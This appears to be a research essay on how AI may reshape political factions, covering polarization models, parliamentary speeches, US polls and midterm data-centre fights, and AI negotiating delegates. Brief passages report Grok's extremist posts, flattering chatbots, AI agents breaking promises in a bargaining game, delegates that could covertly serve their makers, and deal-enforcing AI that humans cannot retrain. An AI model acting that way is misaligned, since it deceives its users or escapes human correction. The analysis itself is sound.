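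An AI adviser could still loosen some voters' ties to a party. A voter who backs her party because of its record could use an AI to track that record far more accurately than she could alone, and she would change sides more readily when the party let her down. A voter who sees her party as part of her identity would have less use for that information.

### When leaders can choose how divided the public is

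In *Polarization by Design*, the model of leaders who can pay to shift opinion, the public faces one yes-or-no question of policy, and a leader can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The policy the leader wants can change from one period to the next. Getting it is worth $H$, and moving public support by a share $x$ costs $kx^2$ in the paper's simulations, so large shifts cost disproportionately more. The furthest shift worth paying for is

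$$\Delta=\sqrt{H/k}$$

Suppose $H$ is 1 and $k$ is 25, so that a leader would pay to move at most 20% of the public. Reversing a policy later costs 0.56 if 65% of the public support it, but 0.06 if 55% do. A leader who has no rivals and doesn't know which policy he will want next gains from an evenly divided public, because he can win a majority for either side at little cost. In the model, such a leader never moves opinion away from an even split, and he moves it towards one faster as the cost of persuasion falls.

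The result is different if two leaders with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is as easy for the next leader to sway as for the current one, so the current leader may build a majority just large enough that overturning it would not be worthwhile for his rival. The paper calls this a "semi-lock". The table shows how large that majority must be when $H$ is 1.

| Cost of persuasion ($k$) | Furthest shift worth paying for | Majority that a rival would leave alone |
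|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of the public | 60% |
| 25 | 20% | 70% |
| 6.25 | 40% | 90% |
| Less than 4 | More than 50% | None |

As persuasion gets cheaper, a leader needs a larger majority to be safe, so competition can make the public more united. But once persuasion is so cheap that a leader could persuade half the public, no majority is safe, and both leaders go back to preferring an even split.

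Each result depends on its assumptions. A lone leader who always wanted the same policy would have no reason to keep the public divided. The model with two leaders assumes that they want opposite policies in every situation, face the same costs and take turns in power on a fixed schedule. It also assumes that only the leader in power can influence opinion. Real opposition parties campaign all the time, and a leader who is good at persuasion may stay in office longer than the model assumes.

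Polarization in this model also means only that people split evenly on one question, whether or not the two halves dislike each other. A country that divided evenly on ten unrelated questions, with different people on each side every time, would be as polarized as possible by the model's measure but hardly tribal in Mason's sense. The model would predict more tribal politics only if the cheapest way to divide people were by the groups they already belonged to.

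The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that hidden persuasion still takes a lot of effort. They estimated that eight weeks of it would shift a vote on basic income by about one percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. But one point would decide the vote in an evenly divided country, and the model predicts that a lone leader would create such a country.

### One adviser for everyone, or one for each camp

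If everyone used the same AI, people would at least hear the same facts, which would help with disputes that rest on false beliefs. But any bias in the AI would reach the whole country. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which an AI alters the opinions people express to one another, and shows how the direction of its bias affects where collective opinion settles. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) discusses a similar danger, which it calls "manufactured consensus". A leader who controlled the only adviser could persuade people with very little effort, and no rival would have the same tool. According to the polarization model, he might use the adviser to keep people divided.

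One adviser might not keep everyone's trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its effect on their beliefs by 28%, and those who were warned argued back more. Politicians could therefore protect their supporters' false beliefs by accusing the adviser of bias, fairly or not.

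Some users already seem to choose an AI that suits their party. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.67 million fact-check requests on the social network X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The reverse was true of Perplexity, a rival.

AI advisers matched to each political camp would have their users' trust, and could use it either to correct them or to tell them what they wanted to hear. The philosopher Dan Williams expects competition to limit this flattery, according to Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI. Grok still sided with fact-checkers*. A public figure can post falsehoods to loyal followers with few consequences, but people stop using an AI that gets things wrong. When xAI tried to make Grok less politically correct, Grok produced many antisemitic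 and extremist posts, and the company had to undo the change and apologise. Williams's argument is strong for facts that users can check, but weaker for questions of value, on which an adviser can flatter one side without saying anything false.

Even a single AI can act like a separate adviser for each camp, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that when people use AI to write replies on social media, the replies lean towards the view in the post they are answering. This makes exchanges between opponents milder but reinforces what allies think. Since people reply mostly to their own side, the paper predicts that the reinforcement will outweigh the moderation.

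Several competing advisers, each with users in every camp, would probably be safer than one adviser for everyone or a separate one for each camp. No single owner could influence everyone, and no adviser would depend on pleasing one side. Outsiders could also regularly ask each adviser the same questions and check whether its answers had become more political. Velez and colleagues suggest this kind of audit for catching hidden persuasion. But people choose their own advisers, and the requests on X suggest that many will choose one their party trusts.

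## What coalitions are forming over AI now?

AI is already an election issue, and the way parties have handled it so far gives an early hint of whether advanced AI will divide people along new lines. The hint is weak because most adults who want work still have it, and governments still need their taxes and votes. A coalition that forms while AI is mainly a worry may not last once AI has taken most people's jobs.

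### How industry created the class cleavage

In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced Western Europe's parties to two upheavals. The building of nation states set capitals against outlying regions and governments against churches. The Industrial Revolution set landowners against manufacturers, and then workers against employers, which produced a workers' party in almost every country. Lipset and Rokkan also argued that parties outlive the conflicts that create them. Most party systems of the 1960s still reflected the divisions of the 1920s, because the old parties had already organised most of the voters.

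Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair set a stricter standard in 1990. In their account, a cleavage needs people who share a position in society, know that they belong together, and have an organisation such as a party or a union. Factory workers took a long time to meet all three conditions. Britain had water-powered cotton mills by the 1770s, but unions and socialists did not found what became the Labour Party until 1900. So if no party has formed around AI yet, that is weak evidence that none will.

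### What politicians say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked for an emerging conflict over AI in 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Multilingual word lists picked out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 5,317 of these that linked AI to work. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers withheld each speaker's party from the model, though a speech can reveal it. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

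Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and 20.6% were to train people. Only 2.3% were to compensate people who lost out, although this category included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income. Parliaments have barely begun to debate who should pay people without work.

| Party family | How its speakers describe AI's effect on work | What they most often propose |
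|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democratic | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Investment and adoption |
| Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic | An opportunity in roughly 80–86% of speeches | Investment and adoption |
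| Radical right | Much the same as the mainstream right | Investment and adoption |

Parties therefore divide over AI mostly along the old line between left and right, as one would expect from Lipset and Rokkan's argument about durable parties. But the social democrats, whose parties grew out of the conflict between workers and employers, are not leading the opposition. Several studies have found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right, yet its politicians praise AI as a source of national strength. Any party that takes up these workers' complaint could win their support, including the radical right if it changes its position.

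Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties talked more about AI's opportunities and opposition parties more about its threats, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. Some of today's critics may therefore soften if they enter government.

All this evidence comes from speeches on AI and work, which made up less than 1% of all speeches even in 2026. A party can also call for regulation in a speech and then vote against it. The largest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media (36.1%), rather than job losses.

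### Worry that crosses party lines

In the United States, people in both parties are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a research centre, conducted in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

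Question wording can change poll results a good deal, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio, more than five to one, was up from about two to one in 2021. Americans are unusual in this. In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults felt positive than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

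A gap between the parties may be opening. A YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a difference of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the difference was 22 points. The two pollsters use different samples and questions, so some of the change may not be real. But in another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

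Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped than the other to handle AI. For now, many partisans do not favour their own side on AI, although they do so even when awarding a scholarship.

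Age may also divide opinion on AI, though the polling is mixed. According to Gallup, 47% of adults under 30 now say AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025, the largest rise of any age group. But in YouGov's June poll, adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to say AI was advancing at about the right pace.

### Data centres and campaign money in the 2026 elections

In the November 2026 midterm elections, the dispute over AI was mostly about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They voted against data centres in 40 of them (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

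This opposition brought together people who seldom vote alike. In Texas, ranchers feared for their water supplies, and Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to become the state's agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his promise to fight data centres was critical to his victory. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an El Paso organiser who said rural counties resented seeing billions go to data centres while officials told them there was no money for schools. In Wisconsin the pressure came from the right. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship, had opposed a moratorium on data centres but backed one after his Republican opponent attacked him over it, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

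In Congress, by contrast, the parties divide over data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member's record on AI from 1, the most sceptical, to 5, the most enthusiastic. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Democrats won control of Congress, but it is hard to say how much AI affected the result. ABC News notes that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, even though campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them. Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had pro-AI records. This finding means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

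The coalition against data centres also doesn't meet Bartolini and Mair's standard for a cleavage. Its members share a river or an electricity grid rather than a position in society. Once a rancher has kept a data centre off his land, he may have no further reason to work with a Democrat from El Paso.

AI companies and investors have formed two coalitions of their own. Each is built around a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. According to Stan, AI super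 PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

Both networks have one arm for each party. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First helped a Republican in an Alabama primary and worked against a Republican in Colorado. The most expensive fight between the networks was in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

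After that, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links a change of tactics by AI super PACs to a backlash in both parties. White's less flattering explanation for this kind of spending is that industry groups back near-certain winners to buy or reward their loyalty and to improve the groups' own record. A donation can't change the result in a safe seat, so the donor presumably wants something else. Donating to get a hearing is ordinary lobbying, but it becomes clientelism when the politician's help depends on the money.

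While the AI industry was moving closer to the Republicans, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, warned in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that Democrats would treat AI as belonging to the Republicans and turn on it when they returned to power, possibly as early as the midterms. The campaign against data centres fits his forecast, although the industry now gives money to both parties.

### Is this the backlash?

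Hall, a political economist, argued in May in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that a backlash against AI had not yet begun. He separates anxiety from backlash, which he thinks requires concrete demands for punitive policies. In a Fox News poll that asked people to name the most important issue, at most 1% named AI. State bills on AI and work were modest, and mainly limited how employers could monitor workers or automate decisions such as hiring.

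Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame. He chose two points because recent estimates suggest each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and losing two points would have defeated Donald Trump in 2024. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates also come from periods when unemployment mostly rose as the economy shrank. With AI, people might lose their jobs during a boom, and Hall expects them to be angrier at being shut out of new wealth than they would be in a recession that hurt everyone.

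The anger could spread well beyond those who lost their jobs, because people judge the economy partly by what happens to their friends and neighbours. It could also reach highly skilled workers, who have seldom led revolts against elites. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, the public administration scholar Jason Anastasopoulos suggests that AI could bring these workers into populist politics, since it threatens intellectual work more than earlier machines did. Leicht compares them to the American dockworkers whose union blocked port automation, except that office workers are richer, more numerous and harder to ignore. Hall is less sure that they will lose their jobs first, because complex jobs combine many tasks and AI may be able to do only some of them. If AI displaced lawyers and lorry drivers at the same time, a party could recruit both into a coalition that cut across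 the old class divide.

Hall's condition has not been met. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, which is too low for it to have recently risen by two points. Concrete demands came anyway. ABC News cites a count by Data Center Watch in which 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums on data centres, and 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions.

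Hall suspected that opposition to data centres was mostly the usual resistance to large buildings nearby. Much of it is, and ranchers would object to any factory that used as much water. But a governor who supports a moratorium is making the kind of demand Hall said was missing in May. A backlash has begun over land, water and electricity bills, but the backlash over jobs that he described has not. Hall also expected the parties to move apart as the debate became more specific, and that looks right so far, if the September polls can be trusted.

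### Can AI companies write the new social contract?

AI companies have offered their own terms. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested national wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested a 32-hour week without a pay cut, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Hall thinks such offers will fail, because the people affected have to win a social contract for themselves. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal, but under pressure from strikes and from rivals with more radical plans. Hall expects most people to see an offer as an opening bid if it comes from the companies that caused the disruption and is designed to keep their place in the economy afterwards. He also expects job losses to bring much harsher demands, such as bans on AI in whole industries.

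Later events give this some support. Two days after voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds them. Another difficulty, judging by the parliamentary speeches, is that several of the companies' proposals would compensate people for disruption, while politicians are arguing about how much to allow.

A settlement imposed from above can survive, so history is less clear than Hall makes it. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889, while his government was banning socialist organisations. Workers did not negotiate these programmes, which he hoped would draw them away from socialism, but the insurance outlasted both him and the ban. But Bismarck was responding to an organised movement and had a state to enforce his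 terms. An AI company can't tax its rivals or bind the next government, and if the threat to its business passed, it would have little reason to keep its promise.

Hall would rather see the companies publish data on how AI is affecting jobs, so that the people affected can bargain with good information. He also suggests that companies commit now to share profits and compensate workers if unemployment reaches a set level. That promise would be more credible in law than in company policy, because a company could rewrite its policy just before the payments were due.

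### Do governments deal with AI companies by rules or by favours?

Companies also bargain directly with governments, which can buy their products or keep them off the market. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face licensing in practice.

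A government has good reasons to look at a powerful model before the public gets it, and some reason to want flexibility, because nobody can list in advance everything a new model might do. But outsiders can't tell how officials use this flexibility. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

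The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better documented. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes two court rulings with opposite outcomes. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

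The government's argument is serious, since no army wants a supplier that can change how its equipment behaves. But it would apply to any AI company that updates its own models, so one test is whether the Pentagon treats other such companies the same way.

This would count as patronage only if the government's treatment of a company depended on the company's political support. Anthropic funds the network that wants stronger regulation, and the government has treated it harshly, while OpenAI's president is a leading donor to the network that wants less. That looks suspicious, but OpenAI also had to hold back a model, and a comparison of two companies proves little. Records of why officials delayed one model and not another of similar ability would be better evidence, especially if officials wrote down their reasons before deciding. If restrictions ended after a company fixed a security flaw,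 that would suggest ordinary discretion, whereas an end that followed a donation or a friendly public statement would suggest a bargain.

The California ruling partly supports the comparison with patronage. If officials punished Anthropic for what it said, they were using public power against a critic, as a patron does when he dismisses a disloyal clerk. But neither court case showed that officials rewarded another company for its loyalty. Even without such rewards, companies have a reason to seek officials' favour when officials can make decisions in secret. In Chandra's example, farmers courted the politician who could certify them for a subsidy. An AI company that could lose weeks of sales to an unexplained delay has a similar reason to stay friendly with whoever can order one.

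The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives officials less room for this. As adopted, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a figure that a company can check for itself. The company must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whatever its politics. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must apply criteria listed in the law, and the company can later ask it to reconsider, or challenge the decision in court. A fixed number goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing. If the Commission has to rely more often on its own judgement instead, European companies will have more to gain from its goodwill.

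## Could AI negotiators replace factions with bargains?

So far, people have fought over AI in familiar ways, through parties, donors and local campaigns. The boldest proposed alternative would give each person an AI delegate that knows her priorities, looks for trades with millions of other people's delegates and makes binding deals for her. If it worked, people could bargain for what they wanted issue by issue instead of joining a side.

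### The Coasean idea

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest version of the proposal. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and his neighbours could settle their dispute without a regulator.

Suppose a factory earns 100 from a process that does 150 of harm to its neighbours. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory can't afford to buy their permission, so it stops. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it between 100 and 150 to stop. The pollution ends in both cases, though the neighbours are much better off in the first. But with 10,000 neighbours, the deal would probably fail, because finding everyone, agreeing on shares and making people pay would cost more than the deal was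 worth. Economists call these transaction costs, and Krier thinks they are the main reason governments fall back on crude general rules.

Krier expects AI delegates to remove most of them. In one of his examples, a delivery lorry's planned route includes a street where a child has asthma. The family's delegate asks a high fee for diesel fumes, and the lorry's delegate either pays or picks another route. A neighbour in labour can use the street for free. In another example, the delegates of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. Krier would use money for commercial disputes and equal votes for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. The state would still define people's rights, enforce contracts and ban anything too dangerous to price.

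Obadia (2026) set out a research programme for ARIA, a British public research agency, on agents that would negotiate and verify agreements for people.

### A trade between two factions

Politicians already make trades like these when they exchange votes. Suppose faction A values winning issue X at 10 and issue Y at 2, while faction B values X at 2 and Y at 10. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 6. If A gets its way on X and B on Y, each gets 10.

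Now suppose the government delivers X this year and Y next year. Once A has X, it no longer needs B's votes and can insist on splitting Y after all.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| They split both issues | 6 | 6 |
| They trade and keep the deal | 10 | 10 |
| A takes X, then insists on splitting Y | 11 | 5 |
| The same, but A must pay B a penalty of 2 | 9 | 7 |

B can foresee this and will refuse the trade, so both end up with 6. Any penalty greater than 1 would make A's promise credible. The two factions could put the money in an account that neither controls, and software could release it when A delivered its votes.

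If factions A and B expect to keep trading, they may not need a penalty for cheating, because A would lose more from B's refusal to trade again than it gained by cheating once. But the prospect of losing future trades won't deter A if it expects to lose its seats. In 1790, by Thomas Jefferson's account, American politicians traded votes on the states' war debts for votes on putting the capital beside the Potomac. Congress dealt with the debts that summer, but the government didn't move for ten years, and many Philadelphians hoped it never would. The bargain held, helped by a law that fixed the date of the move.

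In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built the same problem into a board game for two AI agents. On most boards, at least one agent could finish only if its partner paid for some of its moves. The partner could promise to pay and then refuse. Across six models, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model, though some agents may have run out of chips.

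When the agents could first negotiate a contract that software enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with a software-enforced contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another AI interpreted during the game. Agents seem to have relied too much on these loosely worded contracts and stopped making the other trades they needed. The agents were small or older models playing against copies of themselves, and each game was a single encounter, so they had no reputation to protect.

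### AI mediators and delegates in practice

The best-known attempt to use AI to find political agreement is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a statement. The members criticise it, and the system drafts a new set of statements.

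The tests involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave them more.

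This was good evidence that AI can write statements that people who disagree will endorse. But the groups discussed one question at a time, and nobody had to give anything up by endorsing a statement. The experiment didn't test whether AI can arrange trades across issues or whether people would honor them. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

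*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) comes closer to party politics. Each participant starts as a coalition of one, with an ideal text. An AI mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a text between theirs. Members who prefer it to the status quo may form a new coalition around it, and the process ends when one coalition contains a majority.

The only proof that this process succeeds covers a special case from earlier work by Edith Elkind and colleagues, in which every member of a coalition must approve a move and people move only to larger coalitions that they prefer. For the general case, Briman and colleagues ran simulations with 10 to 1,000 artificial participants, whose ideal texts were sentences about global warming written by GPT-3.5. The best mediator needed about 5 rounds on average, compared with 42 for one that proposed random sentences.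 They did not test the method on people, assumed that the mediator knows everyone's true ideal, and left the problem of people who lie about it to future work.

Real people have used AI delegates on a small scale. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and joins discussions while she is away. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. This is a serious problem for the Coasean proposal, because trades depend on differences. If A's and B's delegates both reported that their owners cared equally about X and Y, they would not find the trade that gives each faction 10.

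The website also had trouble producing agreements that were both popular and useful. The method that best represented the agents' views tended to produce vague statements. A model told to be specific wrote statements a policymaker could use, but they matched the agents' views less well.

Delegates did better when they had exact information about their users' preferences. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, and told each player what her chips were worth to her. In different games, players could ask an AI for advice, have it comment on their own offers or let it trade for them. Groups earned significantly more only when they could let it trade, mainly because people who got advice often changed or ignored it. Even players who did their own trading gained when others used delegates, because they received better offers.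 Yet 44% of players liked the adviser best, while 19% preferred the delegate.

### Bluffs and threats

Even a delegate that negotiates quickly can have a reason to lie. Suppose a mediator asks A and B what each issue is worth to them, then divides the issues so that both report the same total benefit. If A falsely says that X and Y are worth 6 each, the mediator will give A all of X and a quarter of Y. A's true benefit rises from 10 to 10.5, and B's falls from 10 to 7.5. If B tells the same lie, the two factions appear to have identical priorities, and the mediator may split both issues equally, which leaves each with 6. Each faction gains by lying if the other is honest, but if both lie, they lose all the gains from trading.

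Faster computers can't fully solve this problem. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what something is worth to them, and it isn't certain that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary system without a subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each enter the lowest price they would accept, and software would combine these into one offer at a common price. He argues that owners wouldn't benefit from exaggerating. But if everyone has to agree, the owner with the highest demand sets the price and can gain by raising it. His other remedy is to tax people on the value they claim. That would discourage bluffing, but people who truly value their homes highly would also pay more tax.

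Delegates could also make threats with little effort. If delivery companies have the right to use any street, one company could announce thousands of routes it doesn't need, then collect money from families in exchange for avoiding their streets.

Binding commitments can make threats worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same. Neither successor can back down, so they fight. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies that AI agents could use to avoid such fights. If both sides adopt them, neither ends up worse off than under the trade it likes least, but a side could still end up with that trade.

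### When there is nothing to trade

If A and B both valued X at 10 and Y at 2, their benefits would add up to 12 however they divided the issues, and no trade could help both. Goldstein and Salib argue that even people who all want as much as possible of the same resources can gain from cooperating, because they can specialise and invent better ways to use what they have. This is true of land or energy but not of positional goods such as the presidency. A faction that mainly wants to beat the other would also see no point in a deal that gives both sides 10.

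Some people refuse to put a price on what they value. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Those who regarded the disputed issue as sacred became angrier when the researchers added money to the deal, but were less hostile when the other side gave up something it held sacred. A good AI delegate might learn to look for concessions of that kind, but one that treated every objection as a request for more money could make a conflict worse.

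### Unequal bargainers

Easier bargaining doesn't make bargainers equal. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash now. He therefore argues that democratic politics should settle who starts with which rights, as a constitutional question. Goldstein and Salib agree that if bargaining became almost effortless, the main economic question left would be who starts with what. Factions would therefore still have to fight over the starting rights, and the result would matter more because every later bargain would start from them.

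The form of a contract also affects who gains from it. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues designed, some agents could finish alone while their weaker partners needed help. Enforced contracts about who would pay for which moves raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. When the agents bargained over points instead, stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

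Krier proposes equal votes on community questions, and public vouchers so that poor people can afford good delegates. But if delegates can make any promise binding, a party could offer a poor voter money and be sure of getting her vote, whereas the secret ballot now makes such a purchase risky. The law would therefore have to enforce trades between issues but not sales of votes.

### Delegates with two masters

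*The Coasean Singularity?* points out that companies will design most delegates and will want to make money from them. Krier expects competition to keep delegates loyal, because people will abandon any that serve someone else.

That requires people to notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude-based delegates bought and sold real goods for the company's employees. Particle News' *Anthropic's Project Deal Proves Agent-to-Agent Commerce Works* reports that delegates for 69 people closed 186 trades worth just over $4,000. Stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker ones didn't realise they were getting worse deals. On Habermolt, only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion their agent had submitted.

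These delegates were weak or careless rather than disloyal, but disloyalty could be even harder to spot. Many deals might suit an owner about equally well, and a company could program its delegates to choose whichever was best for the company, for example by joining coalitions that opposed regulating it. No single owner would lose enough to complain. An auditor who compared thousands of deals might find the pattern, so auditors would need access to the records.

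### Deals that AI enforces

Krier admits that his system has no outside body to enforce the state's promises, since whoever controls the courts and police can break a contract with anyone else. He suggests public records and automated audits, which would make cheating more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a stronger method, in which groups with different values could agree on a deal that gives each part of what it wants, and then build AI systems whose own goal is to carry it out. The deal would hold even if one group later became powerful enough to ignore the others, as long as that group couldn't retrain or overpower the AI.

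Goldstein and Salib doubt that bargainers would prefer an extremely strong, long-lasting commitment. Free societies already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind people to different degrees and for different lengths of time.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win, just as people can insure a house only before lightning strikes it. Suppose two governments each have an even chance of ending up with all the world's resources, and each values half of them at 80% as much as the whole. Both would prefer a guaranteed half to the gamble, which is worth only 50% as much as the whole. But once the race is over, the winner would gain by breaking the agreement, and no ordinary court could stop it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical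 deal of this kind between the United States and China, which AI would help make binding and third parties would help enforce.

This answers the doubt about strength better than the doubt about length. The two governments need a promise that the winner can't break alone, but they could still allow changes that both accept. Most political trades need much less, as with A and B, who need only a small penalty lasting until next year's vote. A very long deal would also bind people who had no say in it, including future voters, who might discover that it was a mistake. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it lets people correct such errors, and AI that enforced a deal forever would prevent them from being corrected.

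### Would factions dissolve?

A voter who wants low taxes and strict pollution rules may find that no party offers both. Her AI delegate could join one coalition on taxes and another on pollution. It could also find people who share her needs whatever their names or accents, so she would have less reason to rely on the ethnic blocs that Chandra describes. Easier bargaining should weaken factions that people join because they can't find better allies.

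But Krier's 10,000 residents get a good price only because they act together. An existing party or religious movement could use the same tools to agree on demands within seconds and to notice when a member broke ranks. Members might welcome some discipline. In simulations by Briman and colleagues, letting members leave a coalition only with enough colleagues' approval led to final texts closer to what the winning coalition's members wanted. The drawback was that some runs failed to produce a majority when participants never accepted anything worse than the status quo.

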